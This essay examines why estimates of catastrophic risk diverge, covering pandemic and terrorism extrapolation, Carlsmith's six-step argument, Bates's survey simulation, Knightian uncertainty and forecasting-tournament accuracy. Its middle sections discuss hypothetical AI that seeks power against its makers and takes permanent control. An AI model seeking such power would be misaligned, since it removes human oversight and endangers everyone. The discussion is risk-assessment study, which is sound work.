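Natural pandemics leave a better record than nuclear wars because they happen more often and in many sizes. An analyst can plot how often epidemics of each size occur, fit a curve, and extend it to larger epidemics. According to Beard and colleagues, researchers have used an exponential curve for influenza deaths and a power law, which falls more slowly, for deaths from biological weapons.

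The choice of curve matters more the further an estimate goes beyond the data. Suppose pandemics that kill at least 1 million people have a 5 percent chance each year, and those that kill at least 2 million have a 2.5 percent chance. A power law could fit these figures by halving the chance whenever the death toll doubles, and an exponential curve could fit them by halving it with every additional million deaths. Both fit exactly, but for at least 20 million deaths, the power law gives 0.25 percent a year and the exponential curve about 0.00001 percent, a difference of about 26,000 times.

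People may also refuse to extend the curve at all. When the researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills 1 billion people, they disputed that this could ever happen. He pointed out that other natural events could be that destructive and asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not. After thinking through what such a disease would need to be like, they reached a reasonable consensus. Only one still called it impossible, trusting public health services to stop it. The agreement came partly from the conversation, so a simple questionnaire might have missed it.

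Forecasters have much less history to draw on for pandemics that start in laboratories. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that experiments on more dangerous forms of influenza would cause a pandemic. The virologist Ron Fouchier made one, and Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who wanted a moratorium on such research, made the other. Both sides used the same simple two-step model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity fails, yet their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. That gap is wider than the one between Soares and Thorstad on AI.

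Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biorisk study gave a median risk of 0.3 percent a year for deliberate or accidental epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. Their median rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The experts' answers therefore implied a risk five times their baseline, though some might have revised them if they had known when AI would reach that level.

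They thought precautions could undo most of such an increase. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. As AI becomes a possible means of causing a pandemic, past epidemics become a weaker guide, and estimates of the two risks may come to vary for the same reasons.

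### Where the data run out

Terrorist attacks are unusually well recorded, so they are a useful test of how far we can extrapolate from data. In a study of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, death tolls followed a power law. By extending that curve to the whole human population, titotal estimated a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction in the next 50 years.

titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the calculation assumes that the same pattern holds for another seven. If the line curved downward very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times lower. The slope also changed over the 50 years, with an exponent that varied between 1.5 and 3. Across seven orders of magnitude, that difference alone changes the result by a factor of 10^10.5, or about 30 billion. Future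 weapons could make the whole curve irrelevant.

Estimates of extinction from nuclear war have the same problem. The two bombs dropped in 1945 killed perhaps 200,000 people, and extinction would require about 40,000 times as many deaths. To estimate its chance, a forecaster has to guess how many cities would burn, how much smoke would block the sun, how many harvests would fail, and whether anyone would survive on stored food or in remote places. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 limits how likely a forecaster can reasonably think one is to start, but it doesn't help estimate what would happen afterward.

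Knowing how often a disaster happens isn't enough to predict its outcome. Even for asteroids, whose frequency scientists know fairly well, people can only guess whether humanity could deflect one or survive the impact. That may be why the XPT's participants disagreed so widely about extinction from natural causes.

Better data can explain why people agree more about the likelihood of a pandemic that kills a million people, or a nuclear war that kills 10 million, than about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. But nuclear forecasters have only a modest advantage in estimating the risk of extinction, which is that they know the weapons exist and roughly how often they have nearly been used.

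### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is the best-known attempt to write out the whole chain for AI. It covers catastrophe by 2070 from AI that gains power against its makers' intentions. The table gives his original probabilities and the running total.

| Step | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
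| Companies or governments have strong reasons to use it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that never seek unintended power are much harder to make than tempting versions that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek such power, and cause enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until humans lose control for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

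People can settle little of this from history. The first two steps have become easier to judge as AI has improved and spread. But nobody has observed an AI system take permanent control of a society, or try to and fail, so people still have to judge the remaining steps from theory and from experiments with weaker systems.

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 percent. Small increases in the first five probabilities, to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent, are enough to double the total, though none would look like a change of mind on its own. Even the gap between Soares's 77 percent and Thorstad's one in five million, also for 2070, could come from differences that sound almost ordinary. Giving each of six steps 96 percent produces roughly Soares's figure, and giving each 7.6 percent produces Thorstad's.

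Carlsmith discusses two reasons why his total might be too low. First, people may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list of premises tends to lower the total. Six steps at 90 percent each give 53 percent, but twelve give only 28 percent. The number of steps is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, restates Carlsmith's argument and treats an AI's awareness of its own situation as a separate claim. Second, AI could take over without all of the premises being true, so Carlsmith calls the results of such a chain lower bounds.

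### What Bates's simulation changes

Carlsmith gave one number for each step. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, the health economist Bates examined what happens if those numbers are uncertain. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least partly expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's steps but assumed that people would invent AI with general human-level abilities, set no deadline, and separated AI that escapes control from AI that someone deliberately tells to do harm.

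The average answers ranged from 57 percent, for the chance that a dangerous AI could gain enough power to disempower humanity, to 97 percent, for the chance that there would be incentives to build and use such systems. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7 percent, reasonably close to the average of 23.2 percent when Bates asked for the overall probability directly.

For the simulation, Bates randomly picked one person's answer to each question, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 percent, some were around one in a million, and about one in twenty was 50 percent or higher. Bates's headline figure is 1.6 percent, an average on a scale of odds, which gives very low results more weight than an ordinary average does.

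The results lean low because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Six answers of 60 percent multiply to 4.7 percent. If one of the six is 10 percent instead, the product falls to 0.8 percent, and changing another to 100 percent raises it only to 1.3 percent.

The simulation doesn't support Bates's conclusion that people who worry about AI have been overestimating the risk. It draws the six answers independently, so the ordinary average of their product equals the product of their averages, which is still about 18.7 percent. If a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have a condition with a 1 percent chance of death or one with a 36 percent chance, the patient's chance of dying is 18.5 percent, the ordinary average, even though the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 6 percent. Bates is right that the patient would like to know which condition it is, and makes a good case for research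 into whether AI belongs in the low-risk or the high-risk group.

The simulation does show how easily a wide spread can arise. Respondents' disagreements about individual steps were fairly ordinary, yet combinations of their answers ranged from about one in a million to more than one in two. Multiplying the steps produces a wide spread only when there is substantial disagreement about them. When Bates varied each of Carlsmith's original probabilities by no more than 1 percent, the total hardly changed.

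The method also treats answers to different steps as unrelated. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think a misaligned AI would be hard to contain, but the simulation can combine the most worried person's answer about alignment with the least worried person's answer about containment. Bates admits that the method handles connected steps very badly. Keeping each person's answers together would probably produce more results at both extremes, as in the example where one coin flip determines all six steps.

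### Six things that must go wrong, or right

Suppose a forecaster has no idea how likely each of six steps is and gives them all even odds. If a catastrophe requires all six, its probability is 0.5^6, or 1.6 percent. But if humanity must get six things right to survive, 1.6 percent is the probability of survival, and the probability of catastrophe is 98.4 percent. A forecaster who knows equally little about each step can therefore arrive at an estimate below Hinton's or one close to Yampolskiy's.

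Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to show how events combine to cause a failure. An "and" gate means that the failure requires all of several events, and an "or" gate means that any one of them is enough. Much of the argument about p(doom) is about where each kind of gate belongs.

The argument for modeling AI catastrophe with "and" gates, where every step has to happen, is that people have a chance to stop the process at each stage. They might fail to build AI capable of causing a catastrophe, decide not to use it, find a way to align it, notice when it misbehaves, or shut it down. Ordinary disasters are rare partly because several safeguards usually have to fail together.

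One argument for "or" gates is that many companies will build many systems over many years, so safety has to work every time. If each of ten systems has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 18 percent. Bates criticizes the six-step model because it in effect covers only one powerful AI and ignores the possibility that people contain the first and lose control of the next. There may also be several routes to an AI catastrophe, just as Williams and colleagues found that nuclear experts divided the risk fairly evenly among five conflicts.

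Both arguments become weaker when the steps are connected. In 2015, as titotal recounts, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by dividing the race into six stages, giving him even odds at each, and multiplying. Trump won, probably because the popularity that got him through one stage also helped him through the next. Similarly, if alignment is easy, all ten AI systems could be safe at once, and if it is hard, several safeguards could fail for the same reason.

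A realistic model would need both kinds of gate. A catastrophe from any one system probably requires several things to go wrong, but there will be many systems. So 1.6 and 98.4 percent are both poor default estimates. Such a model still wouldn't give a figure in between, because nobody knows how many systems will be dangerous or how closely their failures are linked.

The same choice exists for nuclear war, which could begin through an accident, a false alarm or a deliberate attack. But the historical record limits how much the choice matters. Eight decades without a nuclear war are enough to reject a model that implies one every five years. An equally bad model of AI catastrophe can go uncorrected for much longer because there is no comparable record to test it against.

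### Agreement through copying

People can also give similar estimates because they have read the same earlier estimate. titotal imagines a well-known thinker who puts the risk from some new danger at 5 percent. A few others read this and give numbers close to it, and everyone else then treats 5 percent as the moderate view. If the thinker had said 0.1 percent, that might have become the moderate view instead.

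Scouras writes that people cite Lugar's survey almost always uncritically, even in academic work, and that policy advocates have used its results to argue for important decisions. Johns Hopkins APL (2024) has cataloged publications that refer to the survey, including a 2005 article by the environmental foundation Bellona whose web address mentions a 70 percent chance of "a nuclear terrorist act" in the next decade. Lugar's 70 percent figure was for an attack with any nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon, and his median for a nuclear attack was 20 percent.

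Beard and colleagues found the same habit among existential risk researchers, who often repeat estimates from weak or even discredited work when better ones exist. Alongside their question about a nuclear catastrophe, the XPT's organizers listed earlier forecasts, including Ord's estimate of a 0.1 percent chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war. This is sensible background, but it gives all the forecasters the same starting point.

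Nobody has measured how much of the agreement about nuclear war or pandemics comes from copying. Copying could account for much of the agreement about extinction, where people have few other numbers to start from. But it should bring AI estimates together too. Ord's 10 percent for AI is at least as famous as his figure for nuclear war, and the XPT's specialists in general existential risk, who probably read much of the same work, agreed about AI far more closely than the other groups did. Copying would explain why nuclear estimates are closer only if nuclear forecasters copied each other more than AI forecasters do. Lugar's respondents, who knew he would not attach their names to their answers, seem to have hardly copied each other.

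## Does the spread mean that no probability can be known?

The spread is poor evidence that nobody can know the probability of an AI catastrophe, because how much people disagree about a question is a poor guide to how much evidence there is. A separate and better argument is that the evidence on AI is too thin for a precise probability. But most of that argument also applies to extinction from nuclear war, where the estimates are closer together.

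### Risk and uncertainty

People who say the odds of AI catastrophe are unknowable often borrow a distinction from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. With a risk, we know how often each outcome occurs in a large group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with house fires. When a situation is too unusual for us to put together such a group, we face uncertainty in Knight's sense. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty, where the evidence does not support any single probability.

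P(doom) is plainly uncertainty in this sense. But Knight also wrote that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct when there is only a single case. An insurer cares whether it can measure a risk because premiums from many houses cover the losses on some. Someone who faces one decision has nothing to pool it with, so he turns his opinion into odds and feels about them as he would about any other odds.

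Knight doubted that sensible people treat any decision as completely isolated, since gains elsewhere in life can make up for a loss. He allowed one exception, for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. Human extinction fits that exception better than anything in business. So Knight's text gives little support to people who cite his distinction as a reason for refusing to state odds, though he did think a person's attitude should depend on the size of the stakes as well as the probability.

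Philosophers have since developed a way to express this kind of uncertainty without choosing one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a person's belief as a set of probabilities, like a committee in which each member has a precise opinion. A philosophy paper also titled *Imprecise Probabilities* calls the lowest and highest numbers in the set the lower and upper envelopes.

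If an urn holds ten balls and exactly one is red, the chance of drawing red is 10 percent. If you know only that between one and six of the ten are red, the chance could be anywhere from 10 to 60 percent. A person who gives a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe might mean that the chance is known, as with the first urn, or that 10 percent is one possibility within a range, as with the second.

New evidence can move every estimate and still leave them far apart. Suppose three committee members put the chance of a disaster at 0.1, 5 and 30 percent, then learn something that is five times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it is not. Each member multiplies the odds by five, which gives about 0.5, 21 and 68 percent. All three estimates have risen, but the highest is still more than a hundred times the lowest.

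### Ten people who say 10 percent

The spread of estimates across people doesn't show how uncertain each person is. Suppose ten people all give a p(doom) of 10 percent, but each thinks any number from 0.001 to 60 percent would be defensible. Ten others give answers from one in a million to 90 percent, and each is sure of being right to within a factor of two. The people in the first group are far more uncertain, but a survey that collects one number per person would make them look more certain.

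If ten careful forecasters are each sure of a different answer, at least nine are wrong, so an outsider who trusts them all equally should be very unsure. Their disagreement is a reason to doubt their confidence, but it doesn't show how much evidence exists, because some of them may have ignored the evidence.

The two kinds of uncertainty also occur separately in real data. In the XPT, specialists in general existential risk gave estimates for AI within one or two orders of magnitude of each other, although they had no more past AI catastrophes to study than anyone else. Participants' estimates of extinction from natural causes had a 5–95 ratio of 66,500, even though astronomers have catalogued many asteroids.

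Bates's headline figure of 1.6 percent hides a wide range. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and Bates preferred to present a diagram of all the results. A survey would have recorded only the 1.6 percent. But Bates got the range by combining the answers of 42 people, which treats their disagreement as the uncertainty of one imaginary person. This makes sense for a reader who has no idea which of the 42 to believe, but the range reveals little about how sure any of them was.

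A survey could measure both things by asking each person for a best estimate and for the lowest and highest probabilities they could defend. Some of the disagreement might be shallow. For example, one forecaster might say 0.1 percent but accept anything from 0.001 to 10 percent, while another says 10 percent but accepts anything from 0.1 to 50 percent. Their best estimates differ by a factor of 100, but both consider every number between 0.1 and 10 percent reasonable.

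### The case against any number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the most thorough case against p(doom) estimates. They see three ways a forecaster could persuade a skeptic to accept a probability: past cases, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's own record. They argue that all three fail for AI.

Past cases help only if they resemble the new one. A car insurer has to choose a reference class, the group of past cases whose accident rate serves as its estimate. It might use all the drivers in a city or only those of a certain age, and the choice might change the estimate by 20 percent, which the insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal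 from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The 2023 adversarial collaboration partly supports them, since the concerned participants and the skeptics started from different parts of history and ended with very different estimates.

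A theory can replace past cases as the basis for a probability when it describes a simple enough system. Narayanan and Kapoor accept only one existential risk, asteroid impact, as an example. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is an attempt to predict how much computing power human-level AI needs, based on comparisons with the brain. Even a correct prediction would not show whether people could control such a system.

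That leaves the forecaster's record, which is a poor test of skill at predicting very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they predict, except that one never gives an answer below 1 percent. The other is clearly better, but we would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster scores higher. The two differ only on very unlikely events, and only slightly on each, so luck on all the other questions affects their scores far more than this difference does.

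This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that the two people forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under the first rule. Far fewer would be enough if all the questions were about rare events. Someone who gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance expects about three to happen. If the real chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, a result that would have only a 5 percent chance if the forecaster were right. Organizers could therefore identify people who habitually exaggerate small risks. They would still have to show that skill at forecasting, say, dam failures and plane crashes carries over to AI, which is the reference class problem again.

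After Hubinger's post in September 2026, several writers made shorter versions of the argument. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks it relies on the speaker's reputation when it should rely on data. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, contrasts AI with COVID-19, where epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. Gold accepts that private probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs. He objects to publishing them because the public will mistake "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic for an expert measurement. Harford adds that even an accurate number may be of little use. He describes planners at a mainframe company who forecast world demand for computing power but forgot to ask whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops.

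One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem that more data would not solve. We can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody tries to deflect them, then estimate how much deflection would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of making a product people will buy, so a world in which nobody works on safety can't exist. This makes it hard to estimate what a safety measure would achieve, but it doesn't affect a forecast of what will actually happen, such as whether humanity will be extinct in 2100, because that forecast includes the effects of any efforts at prevention.

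### What people do without a number

Refusing to give a probability doesn't free anyone from acting on one. Say a government can spend $1 billion on a safeguard that would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. If it cares only about average costs, the safeguard is worth buying when the chance of the disaster is above 0.2 percent:

0.5 × 0.2% × $1 trillion = $1 billion

A government that rejects the safeguard because the danger is too speculative is acting as though the chance were lower than that. Its decision reveals only an upper limit on its estimate. If it thinks the chance could be anywhere from 0.01 to 20 percent, it can't decide from that range alone whether to adopt the safeguard.

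Narayanan and Kapoor can't avoid such judgments either. They recount that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They remark that this is about a thousand times too high to call oneself an optimist, which suggests that an optimist's estimate should be no more than about 0.015 percent. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

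A partial answer is that comparing two policies can take less knowledge than measuring a risk. We can be sure that brakes make a car safer without knowing how often it would crash if it had none. But this answer needs evidence about the restrictions, and someone who thinks they reduce the danger could make the same argument.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, for example, acted without having settled on an estimate. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains why he joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had announced right after receiving a Fields Medal that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers did not share Tsimerman's level of concern, but he joined because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were very high. He says he is far too uncertain to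 persuade anybody of a particular position. Still, he thinks that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the work would surely be worth doing, since it would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

Gowers's figure of eight million lives is the world's population multiplied by a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, so his argument assumes that the risk is at least 0.1 percent. If the risk were one in a million, removing it entirely would save only about 8,000 lives in expectation. But he doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1 percent or 30 percent.

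Rough numbers also make it easier to see what people mean. Gold would rather have researchers warn the public in words, and writes that AI "poses serious risks". Readers could agree with that whether they put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent or 30 percent. Harford makes the same point in his own account of Tetlock's research, where he says that nobody can ever prove experts wrong when they predict that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Khan's 15 percent bewildered experts, and they take this as a sign that numbers communicate badly. But if she had called herself an optimist without giving a number, nobody would have noticed the misunderstanding.

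Gold is right that "10 percent" on its own sounds more authoritative than is justified. It would be more honest to give a range and a reason for it, such as "between 0.1 and 30 percent, mostly because I can't tell how hard alignment will be". Hubinger's ">10%" sounds better informed than a single number would, because it sets a lower limit.

Nuclear war is the hardest case for the critics to explain. If only asteroids meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons either, because the record since 1945 mostly concerns how wars begin. Yet the XPT's estimates of nuclear extinction lay much closer together than those for natural causes, the category that includes asteroids. If thin evidence were the main cause of spread, the estimates for natural causes should have been closer together than the nuclear ones. (The comparison is rough, because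 nobody knows whether anyone would survive a very large impact.) Thin evidence allows estimates to differ widely, but whether they do depends on where forecasters start and whom they trust.

### Scoring the forecasters

Before the XPT, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

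Four of the results concerned what AI systems could do. Three were scores on standard tests, and the fourth was a gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
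| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, so the experts' smaller error on AI progress doesn't establish that their higher estimates of extinction are better too. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, and there they were further off. They predicted that machines would capture 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have expected more from new technology in general, which happened to be more accurate for AI.

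The results don't support Shendruk's claim that experts guess no better than anyone else. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a sample of educated members of the public would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of XPT participants for accuracy. The median forecast was also about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so on questions like these, combining forecasts is better than relying on one person's.

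Individual forecasters, however, did worse than two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Their success doesn't support the argument that AI catastrophe is unlikely because the world usually changes slowly. A rule that nothing new ever happens will score well every year until something new does happen, and the two sides disagree about whether AI will be that exception.

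Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had practically no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter did not consistently give high or low estimates of extinction. If they had, we would have some reason to prefer their view. But this was a weak test, because luck has a large effect on scores with only 38 questions and could have hidden a real connection between skill and beliefs about risk.

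In the same XPT results, the specialists did as well as the superforecasters overall, and better on AI. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that if we trust any of these estimates, we should trust the superforecasters over the AI experts. They based that advice on earlier research that found specialists forecast worse.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had predicted that AI would score 97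 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, in 2030, but AI reached 94 percent more than three years before then.

Someone whose low p(doom) assumed slow progress ought to raise it. But the increase should be limited, because the median LEAP expert's estimate was only five times as high for rapid progress as for slow. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They misjudged AI's capabilities much more than its effects on the world, and p(doom) depends on both.

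The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. On one, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would confirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The result will show which group better understood the pace of AI, but it will be weaker evidence about whether such a system would turn against people.

### Four AI forecasters

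The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project that Harford describes. AIRO collects forecasts from four leading AI models, which at its launch in September 2026 were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The institute takes the median of their answers. The next table compares this median with the LEAP experts' answers in May and June to a similar question about a global catastrophe caused by AI.

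| Deadline | AIRO median | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra), a factor of five. Later that month, Harford reported the models' figure for 2050 as under 5 percent. AIRO runs every week, so the estimate may have changed.

A factor of five is a remarkably narrow range for this subject. Four answers would be expected to span a smaller range than 150, but four people picked at random from the XPT would probably still have differed by two or three orders of magnitude about extinction from AI. Either the models' estimates reflect something that people have missed, or they share the same errors.

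In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting on ordinary questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on such questions. But it also describes AI progress as an anomaly where the usual methods keep failing for both people and machines. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The models' record is therefore weakest on AI progress, the subject that matters most for AIRO.

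The four models could easily share mistakes, because they come from two companies and learned from much of the same text. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model also searches the web and reads sources before answering, so all four can find the same surveys and famous estimates. They can also pick up the same errors. For example, the institute's launch post describes Amodei's 25 percent as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, although he had said only that things might go "really, really badly". Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a similar effect among human forecasters. They wrote that once the XPT had published its medians, later forecasters might start from those numbers and adjust them slightly, which would narrow the range without any new evidence.

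Agreement between forecasters is informative only to the extent that their errors are independent. If four forecasters make unrelated errors of similar size, averaging their estimates cuts the variance of the error to a quarter. If the correlation between any two of their errors is 0.9, the remaining share is

0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925

or 92.5 percent, so four forecasters are hardly better than one. They would also agree closely with one another, because most of what each gets wrong, the others get wrong as well. Nobody can calculate the real correlation for AI catastrophe, since that would require knowing the right answers.

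AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses will be easier to check. They cover harm from AI-related epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned systems, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. If these forecasts prove accurate, the models' 6 percent estimate will deserve more weight, but only to the extent that small AI disasters resemble large ones.

The institute could also test directly for copying by rerunning the forecasts with all published risk estimates removed from the models' search results. If the answers then scattered, the narrow range would have come largely from the models finding the same estimates online. If they stayed between 1.5 and 7.5 percent, the search results would be a less likely explanation, but the models would still have been trained on many of the same estimates.

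## Does AI still rank first when the estimates are this far apart?

AI usually still ranks first as a cause of human extinction, even though people disagree enormously about how likely that is. As a cause of global catastrophe, it often ranks second to nuclear war, and the public names nuclear war far more often than AI. The ranking depends mostly on which outcome the question asks about, by what date, and who answers.

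People can disagree widely about the size of each risk and still rank the risks in the same order. Suppose three people put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.001, 0.1 and 10 percent, and from nuclear war at 0.0001, 0.01 and 1 percent. Their AI estimates differ by up to a factor of 10,000, and the third person's estimate for nuclear war is a thousand times the first person's estimate for AI. Yet all three think AI is ten times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

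Group medians can hide disagreement about which risk ranks first. Suppose three people give 1, 5 and 9 percent for AI and, in the same order, 2, 6 and 0.1 percent for nuclear war. AI has the higher median, at 5 percent against 2 percent, even though two of the three people put nuclear war first. To find out whether people agree on a ranking, we have to compare each person's estimate for AI with their estimates for other risks.

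### How many people put AI first

Ord ranked AI first, at 10 percent, ahead of engineered pandemics at about 3 percent and nuclear war at 0.1 percent. AI would still come first if he divided all three figures by a thousand.

In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (XPT), Grilo (2024) found that participants' median estimate of the yearly risk of extinction was ten times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons. If we assume that the answers for each risk form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, we can use these figures to estimate roughly how many participants ranked AI first.

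On a bell curve, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 3.29 standard deviations apart. The 5–95 ratios for AI and nuclear war are 5.69 and 3.76 orders of magnitude, so the standard deviations are 1.73 and 1.14. Now pick one participant's AI estimate and a different participant's nuclear estimate at random. On average, the AI estimate is one order of magnitude higher, and the standard deviation of the difference is

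√(1.73² + 1.14²) ≈ 2.07

A bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.07 has about 69 percent of its area above zero, so the AI estimate is higher 69 percent of the time.

A ranking compares two estimates from the same person, however, and participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war. If the correlation is 0.7, much of the variation cancels out:

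√(1.73² + 1.14² − 2 × 0.7 × 1.73 × 1.14) ≈ 1.24

AI then comes first for about 79 percent of participants. With a correlation of 0.9, it would come first for 88 percent.

This is only an illustration. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the estimates for different risks as highly correlated, but the 0.7 is a guess. The AI answers also don't form a neat bell curve, because the lower half stretches so far. Centering the curves on the geometric means changes 79 percent to 73 percent, because these averages on a logarithmic scale give the very low answers more influence.

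The order reverses near the bottom of the range, where Grilo found that the 5th-percentile estimate for nuclear war was about seven times the one for AI. Most participants who put nuclear war first therefore probably consider extinction from AI practically impossible.

Anyone can calculate the real share from *xpt-lib*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public package of data and code, which contains the individual forecasts and anonymous user IDs. A researcher could match each participant's two answers in an afternoon, but nobody seems to have published the result.

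### Catastrophe and extinction

The superforecasters are the best group for comparing medians, because the same 88 people answered both sets of questions. The table uses medians from Hadshar.

| Outcome | Deadline | AI | Nuclear weapons | Which is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.5% | Nuclear, 50 times |
| Global catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | Nuclear, 2.5 times |
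| Global catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | Nuclear, 1.9 times |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | Nuclear, 10 times |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | AI, 3 times |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | AI, 5 times |

Superforecasters rank nuclear war as the most likely cause of a global catastrophe by every deadline, but they rank AI as the most likely cause of extinction from 2050 on. By 2100, they think AI is half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe and five times as likely to cause extinction. Hadshar concludes from these figures that superforecasters think AI is half as dangerous as nuclear weapons, which is true only of catastrophes.

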